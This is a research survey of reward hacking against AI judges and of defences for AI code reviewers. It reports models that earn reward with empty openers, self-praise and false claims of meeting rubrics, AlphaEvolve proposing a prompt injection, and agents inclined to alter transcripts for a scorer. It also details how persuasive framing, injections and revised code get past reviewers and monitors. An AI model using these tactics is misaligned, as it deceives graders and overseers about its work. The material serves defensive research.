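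### Answers that stopped after the opening line

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one of their training runs that collapsed. They were training a model on questions with known answers. For each attempt, a judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) received the question, the model's response and the correct answer, and replied yes or no. The model received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

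During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and wrote only phrases that normally come before a solution, such as a heading or a promise to work step by step. The judge kept marking these responses correct, although they contained no answer to compare with the reference. The researchers had wanted a better reasoner, and Al Masoud and colleagues report that the trained model discovered this trick by itself.

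Zhao and colleagues then tried ten nearly empty responses on ten existing judges, using five sets of questions. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openers in various languages. The judge from the collapsed run accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, and 90.9% of the time in the worst combination of response and question set. Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average. GPT-4o averaged 14.6%, with a worst case of 53.6%. The corresponding figures were 12.4% and 57.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and 6.0% and 37.3% for OpenAI's o1. All of these models are old now, and judges that the researchers retrained on examples of empty openers almost never accepted them.

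None of the ten responses answered anything, so every acceptance was a false approval. The blank space gives a rough baseline for how much the wording contributed. The rates for the judge from the collapsed run were as follows.

| Questions | Blank space accepted | Most effective response accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 89.0% | 90.9% | 1.9 |
| General reasoning (NaturalReasoning) | 57.2% | 72.8% | 15.6 |
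| High-school mathematics (MATH) | 70.0% | 88.6% | 18.6 |
| Mixed subjects (Multi-subject RLVR) | 49.7% | 70.5% | 20.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 17.9% | 90.9% | 73.0 |

On school arithmetic, the judge accepted almost any response, even a blank one, so the wording hardly mattered. On competition problems, a one-word heading raised acceptance by 73 points, though it gives the judge no instruction and makes no claim about quality. The judge may have been checking whether the reference answer solved the question instead of whether the response matched the reference. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, average acceptance fell to zero on both school arithmetic and competition problems, which fits this explanation. On general reasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the full explanation.

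An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the weakness. On 500 normal responses, the same judge agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Normal responses contain an attempt at an answer, but the training moved the model towards responses unlike those the judge graded reliably.

The pattern was also easy to reach. Zhao and colleagues collected the first sentences of 20,000 responses by GPT-4o-mini and found that they were typically openers with little content. If the model in training wrote similarly, it only had to stop early. On a hard problem, stopping early may even be safer than trying to solve it, because the judge can reject a wrong final answer.

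Anyone who looked at the response lengths would have noticed this collapse, and the model's divergence from its starting point surged at the same time. Self-praise is harder to spot because it can come at the end of an answer of normal length.

### Praise for the model's own answer

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In early runs that concentrated on a few abilities, the reward rose quickly, but the answers did not really improve.

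Huang and colleagues went through the outputs with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks, and built a filter against two of them. In the first, the model opens with praise for the user's question. In the second, it comments favorably on its own answer, for example by announcing that a well-structured and comprehensive response follows, or by adding a note that the response is objective and follows the latest guidelines. The researchers treat both as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

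The researchers described what they saw but did not report how often it happened. They also looked mainly at high-reward outputs, and because language models often praise themselves, the low-reward outputs might have contained just as much self-praise. The effect of the filter is better evidence that the praise was earning reward. Once flagged answers received a score of zero, the reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs subsided, and the researchers could train for longer.

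*AdvancedIF*, from later in 2025, gives a similar account with more of the actual output. It covers the training of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow requests with many separate instructions. The model earned a reward of 1 if an AI judge found that its answer met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. In early runs, it began adding statements that it had followed all the instructions or that its response was perfect, which misled the judge into approving answers that should have failed.

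In one published example, a teacher asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them mentioning fruit or vegetables. The model wrote five jokes and followed each with a note on the requirements it met. It ended by stating that about half of the jokes mentioned fruit or vegetables, but four of the five did. This gave a judge reason to object, but one that relied on the model's statement instead of counting would have passed the answer.

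The researchers also trained a version with an extra criterion against verbose self-evaluation. That version left out the notes and their false claim, but it was no better at following the instruction. All five of its jokes mentioned fruit or vegetables.

In another example, a user asked for an invitation to a child's party with no more than five exclamation marks. The model trained against an ordinary Llama 4 Maverick judge wrote the invitation several times in one response and repeatedly announced that it had revised the text to meet the limit. The model trained against a judge fine-tuned on human assessments wrote the invitation once, without praising its own work, but used ten exclamation marks. The researchers chose these individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often either model broke its instructions.

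### Claims of meeting the rubric

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, published much better measurements in October. They were comparing ways to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning, and the self-praise appeared in the method they were using as a baseline. For science questions, that method worked as follows:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote answers with the rubric in front of it. Its instructions were to maximize the score but not to mention the rubric.
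2. The small model learned to imitate those answers without seeing the rubric.
3. The small model then went through reinforcement learning. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged its answers against the rubric and returned only true or false for each criterion.

A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers produced after 600 steps of reinforcement learning for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each criterion about content. The average score over all answers dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, where 1 is full marks. Only the flagged answers' scores could change, so those answers must have lost about 0.57 points each on average.

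In one case, the task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model described what a derivation would contain, stated that its answer was factual and at least 7,000 words long, and concluded that the response met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks. An answer that long probably would not have fit in the judge's context, which the researchers had capped at 8,192 tokens. A model trained by the researchers' preferred method gave actual formulas for the same question and received a score of 0.648.

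The drop to 0.404 may overstate the damage. Unflagged answers kept their original scores, so nobody knows how much the stricter instructions would have lowered an ordinary answer's score. In a separate test on held-out questions, where GPT-4o-mini applied a similar rule to every answer, models trained with the baseline method averaged 0.682 or 0.815, depending on their size. The loss evidently depends a good deal on the grader and perhaps on the stage of training. Even so, giving full marks to an answer whose derivation is missing is a serious error, and the training made such answers common.

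Nobody asked the small model to make these claims, but the larger model was told to maximize its score. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the larger model's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, that the small model learned to imitate them, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened the claims because the judge mistook them for evidence. This fits the tendency of reinforcement learning to favor patterns that are already common. The comparison with the preferred method, in which the small model never copied whole answers from the larger one, also supports this explanation. After the same amount of reinforcement learning with the same judge, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of that model's answers. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also had a weight of just 0.001, too little to limit such claims.

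The researchers ran the baseline again with milder instructions, asking the larger model only to write a complete answer using the rubric. This time the small model developed a different trick, writing outlines that told the reader what to discuss or provide without discussing or providing it. One outline, for a question about computer storage, called for a quantitative example and a clear final answer but gave no explanation or example. The judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362. Some flagged answers may have been legitimate step-by-step advice, but that can hardly account for such a large drop.

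Both tricks exploited the same weakness in the judge, which found words that matched a criterion and didn't check whether the content was there. A judge that makes this error will reward a claim, an outline or a list of keywords, so a filter against one of them can leave the others effective.

A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its starting version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without a rubric. The rubric gave direct credit for completeness and did less to penalize wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material. The judge did what its owner had asked and the fault lay in the criteria, so this was not a case of steering. Rising scores for poor answers are therefore not enough to show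 that a passage misled the judge.

### A judge with a planted weakness

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if it is present and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular format and self-praise. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. They never told the model about the bonus.

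The model learned to exploit self-praise on both tasks and performed worse after training than before. On a separate test of instruction following, it scored 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training on the clean score alone. On health questions, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 42.8 and 47.4. The reward kept rising while the clean score stagnated or fell, so a developer who saw only the reward would have thought the run was a success.

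On the instruction-following task, self-praise began to rise sharply around step 478, much later than the favored words, which did so around step 116. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the delay with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps: the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, so answers that did the task well were less likely to contain it, and training for the task initially discouraged it. For the favored words it was 1.09. Across the six runs in which the model exploited the bias, a lower ratio went with a later start. Six runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that text that happens to accompany good work spreads along with it.

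Once exploitation began, it usually grew fast. In every case but one, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format, which the model had difficulty producing. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and self-praise in 95%.

The model never exploited the bonus in the two remaining runs, which rewarded blessings in instruction following and the special format in health answers. The researchers think these features were too rare in those settings for the model to come across them in the time available. This supports the idea that a pattern has to appear in the outputs before selection can act on it.

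Since the researchers planted the weakness, the experiment doesn't show how many real judges reward self-praise. The bonus was also large relative to the analysis's threshold for success, which was any clean score above 0.5. A model trained against a judge with a weaker preference would probably take longer to find it.

### Preambles trained on a judge's scores

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Lisa Alazraki and colleagues at Imperial College London and the AI company Cohere deliberately tried to raise an AI judge's scores. They trained one model to write preambles for a second model. For each question, the first model writes two preambles, and the second model answers once with each. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, seeing only the question and the answer. Training then favors the preamble whose answer scored higher.

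The training minimizes

(R − R′ − β[ln(π(p)/π₀(p)) − ln(π(p′)/π₀(p′))])²

Here p and p′ are the two preambles, and R and R′ are the scores of the resulting answers. π(p) is the probability that the model in training writes p, and π₀(p) is the probability under the original model. The expression is zero when training has changed the difference between the preambles' log-probabilities by the score gap divided by β. The researchers set β to 0.03, so a gap of one point requires a change of about 33, which would multiply the odds by more than a hundred trillion. Real training doesn't get that far, but the setting leaves the model free to write very unusual text. Only some of the resulting preambles were fluent.

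On the benchmark MT-Bench, the preambles raised the average score of Cohere's small Command R7B from 7.29 to 7.93. The gain was 0.35 points for the larger Command R and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, the researchers added false claims to finished answers. A statement that most people would give the answer top marks raised Command R7B's score by 0.03 points, and an invented book reference raised it by 0.11.

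The preambles changed the answers themselves, so these gains are not injection effects. Good instructions can make an answer better, but the judge's score alone can't show whether an answer improved or just fit the judge's preferences. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of quality independent of the judge.

### A puzzle with language models as guards

The case that best fits the literal meaning of prompt injection came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches over computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Each program is a possible way to solve the problem. A language model writes variations on the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the new programs.

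The evaluator is usually ordinary code. If the problem is to draw as many connections as possible between 50 points without creating certain shapes, the evaluator counts the connections and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden shape, so wording can't influence the score.

AlphaEvolve was searching for a better score on a puzzle in which language models played guards. The guards' responses affected the score, and AlphaEvolve proposed a prompt injection against the models as a way to raise it.

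The guards were parts of the evaluator, though, and did not review finished work. Manipulating one could still earn points that the solution didn't deserve, much as a false approval would. An injection is also a smaller step in a puzzle about guards, because the solver usually has to question them and is therefore already writing text for them, while a pull request doesn't need to address the reviewer at all.

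The case shows that the idea can come up in a search for a higher score, but one proposal on one puzzle is too little evidence to tell how often that happens. The language model that writes AlphaEvolve's variations could suggest the idea as soon as a problem made it possible, so it didn't have to arise through a long series of small changes. In their conclusions, Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical to the system's performance. When the verifier contains language models, that choice includes deciding what text the search may send them.

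### Attention to graders

Nothing in the collapsed run suggests that the model reasoned about Qwen2.5-72B, and reinforcing short responses is enough to explain the result. Other models do take their graders' preferences into account, and Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) found that this tendency can grow during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader preferred one thing while its users or developers preferred another. The later versions followed the grader's preference more often. The conflict was artificial, and following a grader's preference is different from deceiving the grader.

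An agent's written reasoning may not reveal that it is shaping its output for a grader. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, has a section on unverbalized grader awareness, in which a model takes account of a grader without mentioning it in what it writes. A developer who searched only the written reasoning for references to graders would miss such cases.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in altering their transcripts to satisfy an AI scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would read them. They also found that AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Someone on a forum conjectured that the transcripts had acted as injections, but the report does not establish this. An analyst could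 also adopt the agent's view from reading a long, one-sided account of events, even if no passage was there to steer anyone. Testing the conjecture would mean giving analysts the same record of actions with and without the suspect passages and comparing their conclusions.

### Claims to the judge and orders to the judge

The physics answer in *OPD Before RL* came closest to a directive. Its final sentence stated the verdict the judge was supposed to reach, but as a fact about the answer, not as a demand. The outlines from the second run consisted of commands, but they addressed whoever would write the answer. The statements in *AdvancedIF* and the comments that Huang and colleagues filtered out were also claims about the work. All of this text was framing, and much of it was false.

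One likely reason is that claims were already enough. At step 600 of the run by Wang, Shi and colleagues, all eight attempts received full marks on 41.2% of questions. The rubric score could no longer separate the attempts on those questions, so an order to the judge would have gained nothing over a claim. An order would have an advantage only with a judge that obeyed orders but doubted claims, which seems an unusual combination.

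The published record probably leaves cases out. Researchers found these patterns because a run collapsed, the rewards looked suspicious, or they searched for particular words. The keyword search in *OPD Before RL* covered claims and references to the rubric, so it could have missed an order worded differently. AI companies also publish very little of what their models write during training.

None of these runs trained an executor on the approval of its pull requests. Most of the models were small, and they wrote jokes, health advice, scientific explanations and solutions to exercises. Larger models can also praise their own work, and Reflection AI had to penalize this when training its much larger model. In code review, the equivalent would be a description that reports passing tests and a complete fix when the change has neither. Coding agents already commonly write descriptions that claim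 changes they never made, so training them on the approval of a reviewer that accepts such claims could reinforce this behavior.

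## Ways to make a reviewer harder to steer

The owner of an AI reviewer controls the software that builds its context. That software can delete some of the executor's text before the model reads it, mark the rest as untrusted, scan it for attacks, or check its claims. Deletion has the strongest results against persuasive framing, but it also removes information the reviewer may need.

### Removing the author's text

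*When AI Agrees Too Much* took the vulnerable changes that had been approved with persuasive text, deleted some or all of that text, and had the same product review them again.

| Text removed | Not rejected by Claude Code | Not rejected by CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and code comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
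| All three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

Deleting all the text undid the persuasion for both products, but deleting only the description worked well for Claude Code and perhaps not at all for CodeRabbit. When nothing was changed, CodeRabbit repeated its approvals in only 66% of repeat reviews, so it would have approved about 10 of its 15 again anyway. It approved 11 without the description. CodeRabbit still approved one vulnerable change as long as its code comments remained, and another as long as its commit message did.

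The March version of the paper combined deletion with an instruction to ignore the author's claims, which restored detection in every Copilot case and about 94% of the Claude Code cases. The October results did not use the instruction, so deletion evidently works without it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a similar finding from the study of ALIBI, an attack that plants false safety claims in code comments. The study found that keeping such comments from the reviewer was a better defence than telling it to distrust them. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a 100-sample benchmark in which hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so the strongest reviewers may gain less from deletion.

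Nobody designed the persuasive descriptions to survive deletion. An executor that expected deletion could put its argument in function names, error messages or a documentation file, which the software can't remove without removing part of the change.

Control over the text also helps an attacker who can change the code. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, an agent revised vulnerable changes to address Claude Sonnet 5's objections while keeping the flaw exploitable. The agent succeeded in 33 of 159 cases (20.8%) when the changes had a neutral description it could not edit, and in 70 (44.0%) when it could also rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer. In one of these 70 cases, it protected one of two vulnerable code paths and claimed that an existing check covered the other. That check looked at a different key from the one the program wrote to, but the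 reviewer accepted the claim without tracing it. Removing the attacker's text might therefore prevent about half of such successes, but the rest depend on the code alone.

### What a reviewer loses without the author's account

Without the author's description, a reviewer may reject good work because it can't tell what a change is for. The deletion experiment does not measure how often this happens, because every change in it was vulnerable. Deleting the description can also remove evidence against a dishonest author, such as the false description that led Claude Code to reject a change it had approved with plain text.

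The best evidence on this trade-off comes from a product that reviews an agent's actions instead of its code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may run a command, fetch a web page or take other potentially harmful actions. The agent's ordinary edits to project files bypass it. The classifier, which runs on Sonnet 4.6, sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own messages because the agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved an action. It also removes tool results because they can contain text from outside attackers.

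When the engineers restored the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When they removed the user's messages as well as the agent's messages and tool results, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages give the purpose of an action in words that the executor did not write. A code reviewer could get the purpose of a change from the original issue or the request to the agent, if the executor can't edit them.

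Even with the user's messages, the classifier lacks some useful information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injections.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it might take a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Deleting the agent's text can't prevent this error, because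 the user's own words caused it.

Text from an executor can also return through a trusted channel. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instructions as user messages, so the classifier would treat the task as fully authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the instructions when the first agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still compare them with the real user's request.

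Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company later gave the classifier more information without restoring the agent's account. The software now looks up facts itself, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. These lookups and new rules on handling data cut the miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The software around a code reviewer could likewise fetch test results from the build system instead of passing on the author's report of them.

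A compromise would be to review each change twice, first without the author's text and then with it. If only the second review ends in approval, the text may have made the difference, and the owner can ask for evidence of its claims. This would roughly double the reviewing work, and some verdicts would differ by chance. *Trusting the Tool* cites one result in favor of starting with the code. In a test on finding badly structured code, models adopted false premises from the prompt unless the experimenters asked them to reason from the evidence first.

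### Marking text by its source

The software can mark the start and end of any executor text it leaves in the context. Lermen and Kvapil defeated fixed marks by copying them, so the software can instead generate a long random string for each review and use that as the mark. The executor can't guess the string, so it can't fake the end of its submission. It can still write instructions between the marks, and the model may follow them.

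*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much labels and other defences reduce agents' obedience to planted instructions. The researchers put the instructions in files, logs and other material that agents read while working in a terminal. The agents were not reviewing anything, and the instructions were to do things like create a new administrator account. The table shows average results for the defences compared across five models.

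| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a separate model that screens text | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, another screening model | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing what the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Labels giving the type and boundaries of each text | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injections | 14.3% |

Labels lowered the injections' success rate for every model, but Gemma-3-12B's task completion also fell by 18.3 percentage points. The explicit instructions worked better on average, but their effect on task completion varied even more. Task completion fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B and rose by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, presumably because Gemini stopped abandoning its task to follow injections. Paraphrasing made two of the five models more vulnerable.

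Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks on which attacks worked well, so a defence had more successful attacks to prevent than usual. Across their full benchmark of 19 models, undefended attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time. The tests of labels, instructions and paraphrasing also covered only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models, so the comparison with the screening models is rough.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the owner's instructions override any in the material under review. Some training examples include material that contains instructions, and the model learns to continue its real task instead of following them. One such method, StruQ, trains the model on queries in which delimiters separate instructions from data, so the model has practice treating the two differently. A model given labels in an ordinary prompt may not have had that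 practice.

Some recent commercial models resist injections very well. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. With no additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automatic reviewer of agent actions cut the GPT-5.6 Sol figure to 5.83%. The test doesn't separate the effect of training models to rank instructions from the effect of their other training. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted to each model might do better.

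These methods do little to counter framing, because framing contains no order for the reviewer to override. A label only identifies a paragraph as the author's, which the reviewer usually knows already.

### Scanning for injected text

A known-answer check gives a model the suspect text along with a task whose correct result is known. For example, the software might ask the model to repeat a random code word and ignore the text after it. If the model returns something else, it probably followed an instruction in the text.

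Another check uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Text assembled by a search program often looks like gibberish and so has high perplexity.

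A short injection can go unnoticed when perplexity is averaged over a whole text. Suppose 1,000 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole text rises only to about 22. A windowed check calculates perplexity separately for each short stretch of text, so the 20 added tokens would stand out.

Al Masoud and colleagues summarise a 2024 test of known-answer, perplexity and windowed perplexity checks against JudgeDeceiver, a program that optimises injected text to make a judge pick a particular answer. The checks missed 40% to 100% of the injections. JudgeDeceiver can get past the perplexity checks because it also optimises its text for low perplexity. The known-answer check may fail because the text is tuned to change a choice between answers, so it may have no effect on a model told to repeat a code word.

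Perplexity is better at detecting attacks when the attacker doesn't try to keep it low. In another study in the survey, it detected short score-raising phrases with an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. Pull requests would probably be harder to screen, since logs, identifiers and compressed code contain many strings that no model could predict. A threshold low enough to catch an odd phrase would also flag many of these strings.

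Another language model can screen the text and also recognise instructions written in fluent language. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a comparison of seven defences in which this was among the most effective, though expensive. The other leading method, splitting the text into different tokens, made ordinary judging worse. The choice of screening model matters, because Llama Guard and Qwen Guard stopped few of the attacks in *INFUSE*. Both are designed for chat safety, and an instruction in a configuration file may not resemble a harmful conversation.

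These checks are likely to miss fluent framing. A language model wrote the descriptions that persuaded Claude Code, so a check that uses another model to look for improbable text would be unlikely to flag them. They also contained no instruction that would stop a model from repeating a code word, so a test based on that would miss them too. A detector that looked for arguments in favor of a change would catch them, but it would also flag most honest descriptions.

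### Checking what the author claims

A reviewer can keep the description but give its claims no weight until it has checked them. For example, a model could list the factual claims and pass each one to a separate step that looks for evidence. Suppose whoever deleted the permission check writes that the router already performs it, that all tests pass and that the team agreed to the change. The checking step would trace a request through the router, run the tests on a machine that the executor doesn't control, and look for the decision in the project's records. Claims that it couldn't confirm would not count towards approval. This matters because the most effective claims in SEVRA-BENCH were ones that a reviewer couldn't refute from the diff.

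The reviewer also needs to obtain evidence for itself. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment that added cues to code, including notes that an automated analysis had marked a function safe or vulnerable. The cues influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code as vulnerable. Some of ALIBI's false comments also imitate reports from analysis tools.

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* provides the closest test of this approach by comparing stricter ways of reviewing. The researchers took the 33 changes for which the attacking agent had won Sonnet 5's approval by revising only the code. They reran the attack under each strategy, with up to five rounds of review. Every strategy used Sonnet 5 except one, which replaced it with Fable 5.1.

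| Review strategy | Attacks caught, out of 33 | Total review cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | $12 |
| Default prompt with Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Scan the code with a static analysis tool and resolve confirmed findings | 20 | $50 |
| Inspect the whole change again in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the underlying flaw is gone | 23 | $52 |
| Run a working exploit supplied by the researchers | 29 | $73 |

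A static analysis tool examines code without running it. The exploit strategy is only a reference point, because a real reviewer won't usually have an exploit for a flaw it hasn't found. Among the other four strategies, better instructions for Sonnet 5 caught more attacks than switching to Fable 5.1 and cost less. The average cost per case rose from about 36 cents under default review to between $1.50 and $2.90.

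No strategy, including default review, rejected any of the genuine fixes for the same 33 flaws. With only 33 fixes, though, a strategy could still wrongly reject up to about 9% of such changes. The fixes were also finished work by the projects' own developers, so everyday changes might cause more false rejections.

The table probably exaggerates the benefit of stricter review. The researchers selected these cases because default review had approved them, and they did not rerun default review on them. Some of the approvals may have been chance errors that another default review would have corrected. They also didn't try the stricter strategies on the 126 attacks that had failed under default review, so the strategies might have missed some of those.

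Some stricter reviews failed because they tested the wrong property. In a change to the msgpackr package, the reviewer instructed to find the underlying flaw checked whether an attacker could modify certain shared objects. The flaw was uncontrolled recursion, and the approved code still crashed. In url-parse, even the reviewer with a working exploit accepted protection that covered only HTTP addresses, although it had noticed the same behavior with other kinds of addresses. Checking the author's claims could fail in the same way, because a change can be unsafe even if every claim in its description is true.

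### Using several reviewers

The strategies caught partly different attacks. Together, the five caught all 33, and the four that don't need an exploit caught 30. All four missed the other three. If their misses had been unrelated, all four would have missed about 0.6 of the 33 attacks, or 1.8%. The numbers are small, but the strategies seem to share some weaknesses, perhaps because three of the four used the same model or because some flaws are hard for any reviewer to see.

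Extra reviewers help less when they share weaknesses. Suppose three reviewers each approve 30% of bad changes, and a change merges only if all three approve it. If their errors are independent, 2.7% of bad changes get through. But if half of each reviewer's errors come from arguments that fool all three, at least 15% get through, and adding more reviewers with the same weakness can't bring the rate below 15%.

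Models from different companies can share weaknesses because their developers train them on much of the same text. Attacks often work on more than one model. Al Masoud and colleagues report that JudgeDeceiver's text, optimised on a small Llama model, succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4 and 88% against Claude 3 Sonnet. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, attacks transferred between open models 50% to 63% of the time.

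Even so, committees helped in that experiment. A committee of seven models with different architectures reduced attack success to as little as 10% to 19%, compared with 32% to 67% against individual defences. All of these models are now old, and the results don't directly measure how often current code reviewers make the same mistakes as each other. An owner would need to know that to decide whether another reviewer is worth its cost.

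Giving reviewers different evidence may reduce shared errors more than using different models. For example, one reviewer could see only the diff, another could run the program, and a third could read the author's description. If they all read the same persuasive description, it can mislead all of them.

The owner has to decide how to combine the reviewers' verdicts. In Cloudflare's system, the coordinating agent also reads the author's description, which could lead it to dismiss a specialised reviewer's correct objection. A fixed rule that any serious objection blocks the change would prevent this, but it would increase false rejections. If seven reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of good changes, and their errors are unrelated, the rule blocks about 30% of good changes.

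### Limiting feedback and retries

A reviewer's objections help an executor find a better argument or a more convincing partial fix. In the experiment where an agent revised only the code, it succeeded in 33 of 159 cases when it received the reviewer's full explanation, 25 when it learned only the verdict and the location of the problem, and 19 when it learned only the verdict.

Withholding explanations would also make honest work harder. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* cites SWE-Review, a study of 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. Agents fixed 8% of the patches when given only the verdict and 21% when also given an explanation. The paper therefore recommends giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding the location and explanation of security issues. An attacker might still learn something from the sudden lack of an explanation.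 Withholding feedback also does little if the attacker can run a private copy of the reviewer.

A limit on retries gives an executor fewer attempts without hiding anything from an honest one. Anthropic's auto mode hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A limit of three reviews would not have stopped 13 of the 17 changes in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, which Claude Code approved within two revisions. The limit would also have to apply to the task instead of the pull request, or the executor could start again by opening a new pull request.

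## Training choices that keep injections from being rewarded

A judge that resists every tested injection can still reward a new one during training, because what an executor learns also depends on what it happens to write.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, including stray punctuation, unsupported claims of correctness and fake system messages. Before each run they calculated every pattern's "exposure", which gives the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

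rewards per step = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose each training step has 256 responses. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in one response in 1,000, is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time, but that appears in 4% of responses, is rewarded about three times per step. Testing the judge alone would make the rare pattern look more dangerous, but training would probably reinforce the common one first.

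In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was first in only six. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, exploitation of another pattern began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Rare weaknesses could also matter later. In three of the four runs with two planted patterns, the pattern the judge accepted more often eventually took over.

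The researchers had to plant these patterns in an earlier stage of training, because only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses contained any of them. The study therefore predicts which available weakness training will exploit, but not how often such weaknesses become available. One judge, xVerify, almost never accepted any of the patterns, and no run against it showed exploitation.

An executor may not need a special phrase to get wrong answers accepted. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against judges that saw a solution but not the correct answer. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one published example, a fluent solution went wrong only in its final sum. Teaching a judge to ignore injections would not fix that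 kind of error.

### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

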